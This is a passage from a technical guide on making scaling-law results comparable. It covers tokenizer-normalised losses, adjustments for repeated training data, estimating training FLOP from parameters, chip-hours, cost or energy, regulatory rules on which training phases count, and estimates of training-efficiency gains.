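*Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024) uses a different correction, the unigram-normalised loss, which is the loss per token minus the loss of a model that predicts each token from its frequency alone. Its main conclusion is that larger models need larger vocabularies, and that Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter model should have had a vocabulary of at least 216,000 tokens instead of 32,000. Converting these losses to bits per byte requires both the bytes per token and the unigram model's own loss.

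The 2024 paper supports its measure with a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo traced the high correlation to the mixture of model sizes, since larger models do better on both measures. When they subtracted each size's average, the correlation fell to 0.057. The two measures also give different best vocabulary sizes. Bits per character was lowest at the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256, for every model size, while the normalised loss was lowest somewhere between 10,240 and 48,128.

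Limisiewicz and colleagues came close to the opposite conclusion about scale. In their main experiments, with models that group bytes into tokens internally, the best compression fell slowly from 3.69 bytes per token at 10^20 FLOP to 3.33 at 2 × 10^21. They attribute the disagreement partly to the overhead of large embedding matrices in small models and partly to evaluation. The 2024 team gave every model the same number of tokens of context, so models with longer tokens saw more text. The first bytes of a passage are the hardest to predict, and they have less effect on the average loss when the passage is longer. The analyst should therefore record the evaluation context in bytes, next to the name of the evaluation text.

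### Tokens processed and unique tokens

Training tokens (D) include repeats, while unique tokens (U) count each piece of text once, so D/U is the number of epochs, or passes over the data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe an unnamed language model with 2.6 billion parameters that trained on 61 billion unique tokens for 164 epochs, or about 10 trillion training tokens. Compute depends on training tokens, so the 6ND rule gives about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Using unique tokens instead would make the estimate 164 times too small. What the model learns depends on both numbers, because the 164th pass adds much less than the first.

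Standard scaling laws do not separate the two, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, proposed an early correction. They assumed that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the series gives, approximately, an effective number of tokens,

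D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

where R is the number of epochs minus one and R\* is a fitted constant, about 15.4. This means that each repeat loses about 6% of the previous one's value. D′ then replaces D in Hoffmann's loss formula. Four epochs give 3.73U, or 93% of what the same amount of fresh text would be worth. No number of epochs can take D′ above 16.4U. For the Commission's model, D′ is 1.0 trillion, a tenth of what it processed.

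The formula only allows repetition to stop helping. It cannot represent repetition that makes a model worse, and the team left out of the fit runs in which it had identified that happening. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, revised it by counting every repeat at full value and adding a penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

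P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token, so larger models lose efficiency after fewer repeats. This version fitted better than the 2023 formula, even on the 2023 team's own runs.

Lovelace and colleagues also trained the models recommended by the 2023 formula and by a version of their own formula with more constants. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the 2023 formula recommended 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, which gave a loss of 2.96 nats. Theirs recommended 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, which gave 2.88. Stronger weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small, cut the penalty by about 70%, so the value of a repeated token depends on training settings as well as token counts.

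Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens directly by comparing each repeated run with runs of the same model on fresh text. A token in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of the repeats fell to one half after about five epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten at 300. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare ended with a higher loss than one epoch on the same text, which the 2023 formula rules out. The order of the repeats also mattered, since replaying one portion of the data several times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte at identical counts.

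For a run that repeats its data many times, the choice of formula can matter more than anything else in the conversion. The 2023 formula predicts that the Commission's model has a loss 0.048 nats per token higher than it would with 10 trillion fresh tokens, or about 0.02 bits per byte at an assumed 4.0 bytes per token. Chai and Xiong fitted the increase as 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z is R × N/U. For this model z is 6.9, which gives an increase of 0.16, roughly ten times higher. Their fit used runs of at most 16 epochs and 361 million parameters, so applying it to this model is a long extrapolation, while the 2023 fit is too optimistic by construction.

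The table should hold both U and D for every run. Tokens repeated in a second epoch can be counted as fresh data with little error. Runs with dozens of epochs are best left out of any fit of β, because if the larger runs in a ladder repeat more text, the loss curve will flatten early and the fitted β will be too small.

### Losses on different texts

Even correctly converted losses are not comparable if the teams measured them on different texts, because some texts are more predictable than others and so have a different floor E. Limisiewicz and colleagues evaluated their English models on C4, a collection of web pages, while *Byte Language Models* uses 18,523 documents that include books, Reddit posts, computer code and Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues found that only 29 of the 51 scaling papers they examined describe the evaluation at all.

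Comparing bits per byte across languages can be very misleading. Limisiewicz and colleagues got 0.960 bits per byte on English and 0.337 on Hindi with the same compute. Hindi needs about 2.6 times as many bytes to express the same content, so most of the gap comes from how computers store the script.

The team checked this by inserting meaningless bytes between the original bytes of English text, doubling its length. The score fell to 0.492.

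Floors are also hard to estimate. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted Hoffmann's formula to Hoffmann's runs on C4 and got a floor of 1.87 nats per token. That is 0.18 above Hoffmann's original floor, which comes from a different text. The difference in text may not explain the whole gap, because Epoch AI's refit changed the original floor by 0.12 using the same text.

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, worked out what does carry over. They trained 88 models on each of six datasets, some all code and some with almost none, and paired models that had the same N and D. The losses on two datasets, L₀ and L₁, followed

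L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

where E₀ and E₁ are the two floors, and K and κ are fitted constants. If κ is 1, the two datasets have the same scaling exponents. Across all pairs it ran from 0.88 to 1.13, so an α of 0.35 on one dataset could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.40 on another. Exponents for the loss above the floor can therefore be pooled, with an allowance for a spread of that size. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) follows a similar rule: it compares exponents and the positions of the best settings with an earlier study, but not the losses, because the tokenizers differ.

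Loss differences within a study are the other quantity worth pooling, because subtracting two losses on the same text cancels the floor. These differences still depend on K, which ranged from 0.55 to 1.72, so a drop of 0.1 nats on one text may correspond to a drop of 0.05 or 0.17 on another. Dividing by a second loss difference from the same study removes most of this dependence. As an invented example, suppose a new recipe lowers the loss by 0.06 in one study and 0.03 in another, while ten times the compute lowers it by 0.15 and 0.075 respectively. The raw gains differ by a factor of two, but in both studies the recipe's gain is 0.4 times the gain from ten times the compute.

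A few runs on a shared text can link two studies more directly. Brandfonbrener and colleagues translated a scaling law fitted on one dataset to other datasets, using only eight models trained on each. The translated laws explained about 99% of the variation across all 88 models trained on each new dataset. Laws fitted to the eight models alone explained between 45% and 98%, depending on the dataset.

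## Converting compute to FLOP

Developers do not usually report training compute, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Most reports give less direct figures, such as parameters and tokens, chip-hours, cost or energy use. An analyst can convert these to FLOP either by counting the arithmetic operations that the model's design requires or by multiplying the chips' speed by their running time. The two methods use different information, so when a report allows both, the analyst can check one against the other.

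### Units

Nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, in which a chip repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for a database of AI models, counts each multiply-add as two FLOP because chip makers usually rate their chips that way. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 comparison of training runs, also counts adds and multiplies separately. If a paper counts each multiply-add as one operation, the analyst has to double its total.

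One petaFLOP/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Researchers use the abbreviation "FLOPS" for both a count of operations and a speed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists training compute in "GFLOPS/Token", which is a count, while *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) lists "TFLOPs/GPU", which is a speed. A figure per token or per training run is a count, and a figure per chip is nearly always a speed.

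### Where 6ND comes from

The rule C ≈ 6ND follows from the computation done on each token during training. The steps below combine the derivation by Kaplan and colleagues with the one in *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025).

1. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the pass costs 2N.
2. In the backward pass, the training program works out how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, or 4N.
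3. The total is 6N per token, so D tokens cost 6ND.

Freezing a parameter (leaving it unchanged while the rest of the model trains) saves two of the six operations, so Erben and colleagues count four FLOP per token for each frozen parameter. This matters when developers add a new component to a finished model.

The N in this formula leaves out input embeddings, and including them can cause a large error for a small model. Epoch AI calculates the compute for the original transformer, a 2017 translation model with 213 million parameters, layer by layer and gets 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP. The model trained on 7.5 billion tokens, so 6ND with all 213 million parameters gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is 38% too high. Leaving out the roughly 62 million input embedding parameters gives 6.8 × 10^18.

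### Long contexts

The rule leaves out some arithmetic that involves no parameters. In the attention step, a transformer compares each token with the other tokens in its context, so the cost per token grows with the context length, S. For a model with l layers of width d, Kaplan and colleagues put this cost at 2ldS in the forward pass, which makes 6ldS with the backward pass included. Since N is about 12ld²,

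attention cost ÷ 6N ≈ S/(12d)

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" ignores the attention term because its contexts had 1,024 tokens and most of its models were much wider than about 85 (1,024/12). Contexts are now far longer. The table shows how much attention adds to 6ND at different widths and context lengths.

| Width | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 33% | 67% | 1,067% |
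| 4,096 | 8% | 17% | 267% |
| 16,384 | 2% | 4% | 67% |

Llama 3.1 405B is a useful test because Meta published the details. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Meta's own figure. Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% higher. The table accounts for the difference. The model's width is 16,384, and about 95% of its training used sequences of 8,192 tokens, where attention adds 4%. The other 5% used sequences of about 131,000 tokens, where attention adds 67%. The weighted average is 7.3%, with nearly half coming from the longer sequences, and it brings the total to 4.07 × 10^25.

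A narrower model trained entirely on long sequences would need a much larger correction, and its size would depend on the counting convention. The formula in *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (2023) has an attention term twice as large as Kaplan's, probably because it also counts the step that combines the information from the other tokens. For a model of width 4,096, moving from 4,096-token to 131,072-token sequences multiplies the training compute by 3.4 with Kaplan's term and by 5.4 with the larger one. Some teams count only the comparisons with earlier tokens, about half of the total, because language models don't use the rest.

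The European Commission's guidelines use a different test for when 6ND is safe, requiring the number of parameters to be well above one-twelfth of the context length. For a context of 131,072 tokens, one-twelfth is about 11,000, and any modern language model has more parameters than that. The Commission cites Kaplan and colleagues, whose condition applies to the model's width, so the reference to the number of parameters is probably a mistake, and analysts should use the width instead.

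### Sparse models

For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the active parameter count. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Its 17 trillion training tokens give 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count would make the estimate 31 times as high.

Some models instead set a fixed share of their individual parameters to zero, and Erben and colleagues count only the nonzero ones. Their advice is less convincing for models that store parameters in one bit. They divide 6 by the energy saving and suggest that the 6 in 6ND could fall to about 0.16 for such models. But elsewhere they say that every operation should count equally, whatever its precision. Saving energy does not reduce the number of operations, so it should not change the FLOP count.

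### Counting chip time

The hardware method needs no information about the model:

C = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory and from other chips. Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, a 2020 image model from OpenAI. OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of work on V100 chips, which can do 125 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, this comes to

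2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Two of these inputs are assumptions. OpenAI did not state the utilisation, and Epoch AI inferred the 16-bit format from the date and the size of the company.

Number formats matter because chips run faster on shorter numbers. Erben and colleagues estimate that halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations per second. For the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, the Commission uses the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and the 8-bit peak is about twice that. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it for one week on one V100 but did not report the format. Epoch AI cites it as a case where the missing detail could change the estimate by a factor of four. Format affects only the peak speed in the formula. Epoch AI, the Commission and Erben and colleagues all count an 8-bit operation the same as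 a 32-bit one. Erben and colleagues justify this by noting that models trained with the same FLOP count perform almost equally well in 16-bit and 32-bit formats.

Utilisation is usually the least certain input. OpenAI assumed about 33% in 2018, Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20–60%. Meta measured 43% for Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips and 38% with the longest sequences. These are all shares of peak speed. Monitoring software often reports a different "GPU utilisation", the share of time a chip was busy, which can be close to 100% in a run at 40% of peak speed.

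Llama 3.1 405B can also be used to test the hardware method. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey that now covers later models too, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the model. That is 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed, or 4.4 × 10^25 at Meta's speed of 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip. The lower figure is about 9% above the detailed operation count. The hours may include some work other than pre-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that chip failures reduced utilisation by only about 1%, too little to explain the gap.

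This agreement is closer than usual. Across 23 models in Epoch AI's database, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Larger gaps usually mean that one of the inputs is wrong. For example, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, based on 370,000 H100-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. By 6ND, that figure would require training on 108 trillion tokens, three times the highest token count in *UberWeb*'s list. Even with 36 trillion tokens, the utilisation would have been only 16%. Either the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or the hours include work that 6ND does not count, such as running a larger model to teach the smaller one.

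### DeepSeek-V3 both ways

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives all the inputs for both methods. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million H800 chip-hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips and the same 16-bit peak speed.

| Method | Calculation | FLOP |
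|---|---|---|
| 6ND with active parameters | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 6ND with total parameters | 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Detailed operation count | 250 billion per token × 14.8 trillion | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Chip time at 30–50% utilisation | 2.664 million hours × 989 trillion per second × 0.3 to 0.5 | 2.8 to 4.7 × 10^24 |

Using the total parameter count gives 6.0 × 10^25 operations, which overstates the compute by a factor of 18. At peak speed, the chips could have done only 9.5 × 10^24 operations in the reported chip-hours, less than a sixth of that estimate. An analyst who isn't sure whether a published parameter count is total or active can often find out by comparing the resulting compute with what the chips could have done at peak speed.

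Zhao and colleagues, who also work at DeepSeek, give a detailed count of 250 billion FLOP per token, 13% more than the 222 billion from 6N. For Llama 3.1 405B at the same sequence length of 4,096 tokens, they give 2,448 billion, less than 1% more than 6N. Much of the difference between the two percentages is probably due to attention, which makes up a larger share of the compute when few parameters are active.

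Zhao and colleagues also measured the speed of the training run at 385 trillion FLOP per second per chip, or 39% of the 16-bit peak. Multiplying this by the chip-hours gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the detailed count exactly. The match isn't a further check, because the speed is equivalent to 250 billion FLOP per token at the run's throughput of 273 billion tokens per day on 2,048 chips. They also give a speed of 432 trillion, or 44%, which counts every comparison in attention instead of only those with earlier tokens and brings the total to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The chip-hours may not be independent of the token count either, since 2.664 million is exactly 14.8 trillion tokens times the 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens that the technical report also gives.

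The model's number format could cause a larger error. DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit format, but Zhao and colleagues measured utilisation against the 16-bit peak. Combining the 8-bit peak with a utilisation of 40% would give 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the right answer. The peak speed and the utilisation must refer to the same format. When a chip runs several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the shortest format and accepting an overestimate. That is reasonable for a regulator, but in a pooled fit it would overstate the compute of mixed-format runs relative to the others.

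For the pooled table, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is the best entry as long as most other rows also use 6ND. A detailed count is more accurate for a single model, but mixing detailed counts with 6ND estimates creates differences between rows that are unrelated to scale. The gap between 3.3 × 10^24 and 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP should be recorded in the uncertainty column.

### Reports in dollars or energy

Converting a cost or an energy figure means first working back to chip-hours, which requires more assumptions.

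DeepSeek's much-quoted cost of $5.576 million is 2.788 million chip-hours, the total for all training phases, multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. It leaves out earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about $2.75 million and 1.376 million H100-hours for Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, which is also $2 per hour. Neither dollar figure adds information about compute beyond the chip-hours. For Olmo, 6ND with 6.1 trillion tokens gives 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would mean a utilisation of only 24% over those hours, so they may include phases other than pre-training.

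When a report gives only a cost, the analyst has to assume a price per chip-hour and decide what else the money paid for. A developer that owns its chips may calculate the cost from the purchase price, and a total budget may include salaries and failed runs.

For energy, Epoch AI's formula for power draw can be run in reverse:

power = building overhead × server overhead × rated power per chip × number of chips

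Building overhead, which covers cooling and other losses, is 1.08 for 2025 in Epoch AI's figures. Server overhead, which covers the other hardware in the servers, is 1.82. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, and multiplying by both overheads gives about 1.38 kilowatts per chip. Dividing an energy figure by this gives the chip-hours. Because the formula gives peak power and chips usually draw somewhat less, the result is more likely to be too low than too high. The analyst also has to find out whether the reported energy covers the whole building or only the chips, because the two differ by almost a factor of two.

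The next table shows how these assumptions accumulate. It describes a hypothetical run of 5 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, as it might appear in three different reports.

| Report | What the analyst does not know | Possible FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million H100-hours | Utilisation, 30–50% | 5.3 to 8.9 × 10^24 |
| 6.9 gigawatt-hours | Utilisation, and whether the figure covers the building or only the chips | 5.3 to 17 × 10^24 |
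| $10 million | Utilisation, and a price between $1.50 and $4 per hour | 2.7 to 12 × 10^24 |

The ranges in all three rows apply only if the analyst knows the type of chip. If the chip is unknown, the ranges are much wider, because an older Nvidia chip, the A100, has a peak of about 300 trillion FLOP per second, less than a third of the H100's.

### Which training phases count

Two analysts with complete information can still get different totals if they count different phases of training. Three sets of rules for what to count are in use. The European Commission's guidelines help developers work out whether a model has reached 10^25 FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes that it poses systemic risks. Erben and colleagues advised on the same threshold. Epoch AI's rules are for recording published models consistently.

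| | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Included | Included | Separate column |
| Private synthetic data | Included, with discarded samples | Excluded if other models could use it | No specific rule |
| Weights from earlier models | Sum of their compute | Largest model only, or the sum of separate contributions if merged | Includes base models used as components |
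| Method | Either, accurate within 30% | Chip time preferred | Operation count preferred |

Synthetic data is text that a model has generated for training. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues exclude this compute because another developer could reuse the data, though they acknowledge that the AI Act lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count.

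The rules also differ for models that incorporate existing ones. For a merged model, which combines several sets of weights into one, Erben and colleagues add the compute that went into each component and count any shared base once. For a new model built from existing weights, they count only the largest component. If a developer assembled a mixture-of-experts model from ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, their rule would give 10^25 and the Commission's would give 10^26. They admit that a developer could exploit their rule to hide compute.

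In an invented example, a developer starts a new model from two earlier ones that took 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP, uses 1 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data, and fine-tunes with 0.5 × 10^24. The Commission's total is 6.5 × 10^24, the sum of all four amounts. Erben and colleagues' total is 3.5 × 10^24, the larger earlier model plus the fine-tuning. Epoch AI would record 5 × 10^24 for the two earlier models and put the 0.5 × 10^24 in its fine-tuning column. The highest total is almost twice the lowest, a difference far larger than the 30% error the Commission allows.

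Both the Commission and Erben and colleagues exclude failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers. The Commission also excludes evaluations and the recalculation of intermediate results to save memory. A chip-time estimate will include this recalculation unless the utilisation figure counts only the operations that the model needs, as Meta's and DeepSeek's do.

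Erben and colleagues favour chip time for regulators, who can ask for records of hours and utilisation, because it covers any training technique and reveals less about a model's design. Epoch AI prefers operation counts because outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation. Anyone pooling published results is also an outsider, so the operation count should be the main entry wherever N and D are available, with chip time as a check. Erben and colleagues suggest taking the geometric mean of the two, but averaging an estimate that has known inputs with one that relies on a guess would usually give a less accurate result than the operation count alone.

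Which training phases to count depends on what the analyst wants to predict. Developers normally measure loss on the pre-trained model, so a fit of loss should use only pre-training compute. Exam scores and time horizons usually describe the finished model, so a fit of those should also include compute from later phases. The choice makes little difference for DeepSeek-V3, since pre-training took 96% of the reported chip-hours, context extension 4% and post-training 0.2%.

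### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a grader or another model scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. Reinforcement learning can use far more compute than DeepSeek-V3's post-training did. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, went to post-training. If V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is the other 80%, post-training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

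6ND misses part of this work because generating an answer also takes compute. Generating a token costs about one forward pass, or 2N, and training on it costs 6N:

C ≈ 2N × tokens generated + 6N × tokens trained on

If the developer trains on every token once, the total is 8N per token. If it keeps only 10 of every 100 answers, generation uses 200N for every 60N of training, and counting only the training would miss 77% of the compute. The gap is larger for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating one move through self-play takes 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it takes 10^11, so generation took about 540 times as much compute. They count the self-play in full because the moves came from the model's own current state and would be of little use for training another model.

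Reports from 2026 treat post-training compute inconsistently. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists a separate 140,000 H100-hours for the reinforcement learning stage of Llama-Nemotron, an Nvidia model based on Llama 3, but gives only a single total for Olmo 3.1. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, it lists the amount of data in each phase but no chip-hours. *UberWeb* uses 6ND with one token count per model and no separate entry for post-training. The latest entry in Epoch AI's *Changelog*, from July 2025, does not mention reinforcement learning. Under Epoch AI's existing rules, reinforcement learning compute would go in the fine-tuning column, which covers any separate phase that starts from a pre-trained model.

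At 30–50% utilisation, Llama-Nemotron's 140,000 hours would be 1.5 to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the pre-training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. This estimate is probably too high, because Zhao and colleagues point out that memory speed limits how fast chips can generate text, so utilisation is likely to be lower during reinforcement learning than during pre-training. The shares for Llama-Nemotron and DeepSeek-R1 differ widely, so adding a standard percentage to every model would be a poor substitute for a reported figure.

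The pooled table therefore needs separate columns for pre-training and post-training compute, with post-training split into generation and training if the developer reports both. If a report omits post-training, that cell should stay empty, because entering zero would make a model with heavy reinforcement learning look unusually good for its compute. In a fit of exam scores, that model's pre-training figure is only a lower bound on the compute used to reach its score.

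## Adjusting for training efficiency

Converting petaFLOP/s-days to FLOP, or bits to nats, follows from definitions and doesn't depend on how good the model turned out to be. Adjusting for efficiency means estimating how much compute a reference recipe would have needed to get the same result. Usually nobody has trained the reference model, so the estimate comes from a fitted formula or a trend. It has its own error, often larger than the error in the FLOP figure, and belongs in a separate column beside the unadjusted value.

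Analysts make one adjustment for runs whose ratio of tokens to parameters was far from compute-optimal and another for improvements in training methods over time.

### Compute-optimal equivalents

The compute-optimal equivalent of a run is the least compute that would reach the same loss, according to a scaling law. By 6ND, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the smallest Llama 3.1 model, took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla data in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) has A = 482, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

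1. Add the size term and the data term to get the reducible loss. Here A/N^α is 0.173 and B/D^β is 0.032, so the total is 0.205 nats.
2. Divide that total as the cheapest run would. In the cheapest run, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, because otherwise moving compute between parameters and tokens would lower the loss at no cost. The size term is then 0.105 and the data term 0.100.
3. Solve each term for its quantity, which gives 34 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens.
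4. Apply 6ND again. The compute-optimal equivalent is 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The actual run therefore used 5.5 times the compute needed to reach its loss. The floor E does not affect the calculation because it is the same for both runs.

The compute equivalent is very sensitive to the constants. It varies as the reducible loss to the power −5.6, so a 1% error in the reducible loss changes it by about 6%. Hoffmann's original constants give 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP for the same run, more than twice the refit's figure, although both fits use the same experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues trace the difference to an optimiser that stopped too early in the original fit, which is a good reason to prefer the refit. But they had to read the losses of 240 runs from the colours in a published chart, to a precision of about 0.01.

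The example is also far outside the data. Hoffmann's runs used 5 to 500 billion tokens, so 15 trillion is 30 times the largest count, and the data term is reliable only if β stays the same up to that size. The model also has 1,875 tokens per parameter, nearly 100 times the optimum, and Hoffmann's formula is least accurate for runs far from the optimal ratio. Better text may change the constants too, since Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which higher-quality data lowered the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Even if the data term were zero, the equivalent would be at most 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because more text cannot make up for too few parameters. A fair entry for the table is 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, with a range that extends to about 3 × 10^23.

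The correction matters most when it differs between models in the same ladder. The next table applies the same steps to the three sizes of Llama 3.1, with the token count rounded to 15 trillion.

| Parameters | Compute used (FLOP) | Compute-optimal equivalent (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 5.5 |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 |
| 405 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 1.1 |

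The largest model used 51 times as much compute as the smallest, or about 260 times as much after adjusting for training efficiency. The adjustment lowers any slope of performance against log compute, measured between these two models, by 30%. It also widens the compute gap between the two smaller models more than the gap between the two larger ones, so a curve that seemed to flatten at the top becomes straighter.

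### The Llama and Qwen experiment

Whitfill and colleagues found this kind of flattening when they compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They reasoned that if developers train every size in a family with the same algorithms, log time horizon should rise linearly with log compute, with the same slope in both families. They estimated time horizons from benchmark scores and, for Llama, also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

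They fitted 30 data points with a shared slope and a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the constants left over (an R² of 0.906). When they replaced raw compute with compute-optimal equivalents, R² rose to 0.949. The correction has no constants tuned to the time horizons, so the improvement doesn't come from a more flexible model.

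This is still weak evidence for a universal slope. Each model contributes a point for every benchmark, so the 30 points come from far fewer independent models. Some flattening also remained after the correction. A version that let the slope decline as compute grew reached 0.972, and the fitted slope did decline.

Another weakness is that the models within each family may differ in more than scale. Whitfill and colleagues assume that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, played little part in either family. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, could use Qwen 2.5 only when they allowed distilled models into their data. On their capability scale, which links 38 benchmarks, the slope (the gain per unit of log compute) was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, and they could not explain the difference. Correcting for the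 token ratio would lower the Llama 3.1 slope further.

### Estimates of progress over time

The adjustment for better training methods multiplies a run's compute by an efficiency factor:

efficiency-adjusted compute = C × g^t

Multiplying a run's compute by g^t adjusts it for training efficiency, where g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year and t is the number of years since the reference recipe. Many researchers call the result effective compute. If g is 3, a run of 10^24 FLOP in 2025 counts as 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP with a 2022 recipe.

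Many later studies start from the historical estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, which is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year. Its 90% interval of 2 to 22 months corresponds to gains of 64-fold to 1.5-fold per year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold gain per year, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 37, by dividing the growth in time horizons by their shared slope and subtracting the growth in compute.

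The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues uses a similar idea, in which a model's capability score is

S = k × ln C + b

They first estimated k, the return to compute, within the Llama families. They then calculated b, the quality of the recipe, for every model and measured how fast it rose among leading models. The rise was 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, so efficiency improved by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Because k is in the exponent, small differences in it have large effects. Using k from Llama 2 gives a factor of 4 a year, using k from Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the whole range is 1 to 50.

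Estimates from 2026 of how fast training efficiency improves differ widely. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February newsletter from Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives a personal best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, counting both pre-training and post-training. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) gives a much lower figure, based on a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. With the training text fixed and the model's size limited, efficiency improved by about 1.6 times a year between 2019 and 2026. Including better use of data raises this to roughly 2.2.

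*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) averaged four earlier estimates and got 2.5 times a year. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running models at a fixed score. That quantity suits Tadepalli's question about AI research, but it is the wrong one for adjusting training compute.

| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.5 to 64 |
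| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizons | 3.5 | 1.9 to 37 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on linked benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, as a best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Gundlach, 2026 | Fixed text, limited model size | 1.6 | Not given |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mostly the cost of running models | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

Over three years, training efficiency that improves 1.6 times a year improves about 4 times in total, while efficiency that improves 10 times a year improves 1,000 times. That gap is far larger than any likely error in converting chip-hours to FLOP.

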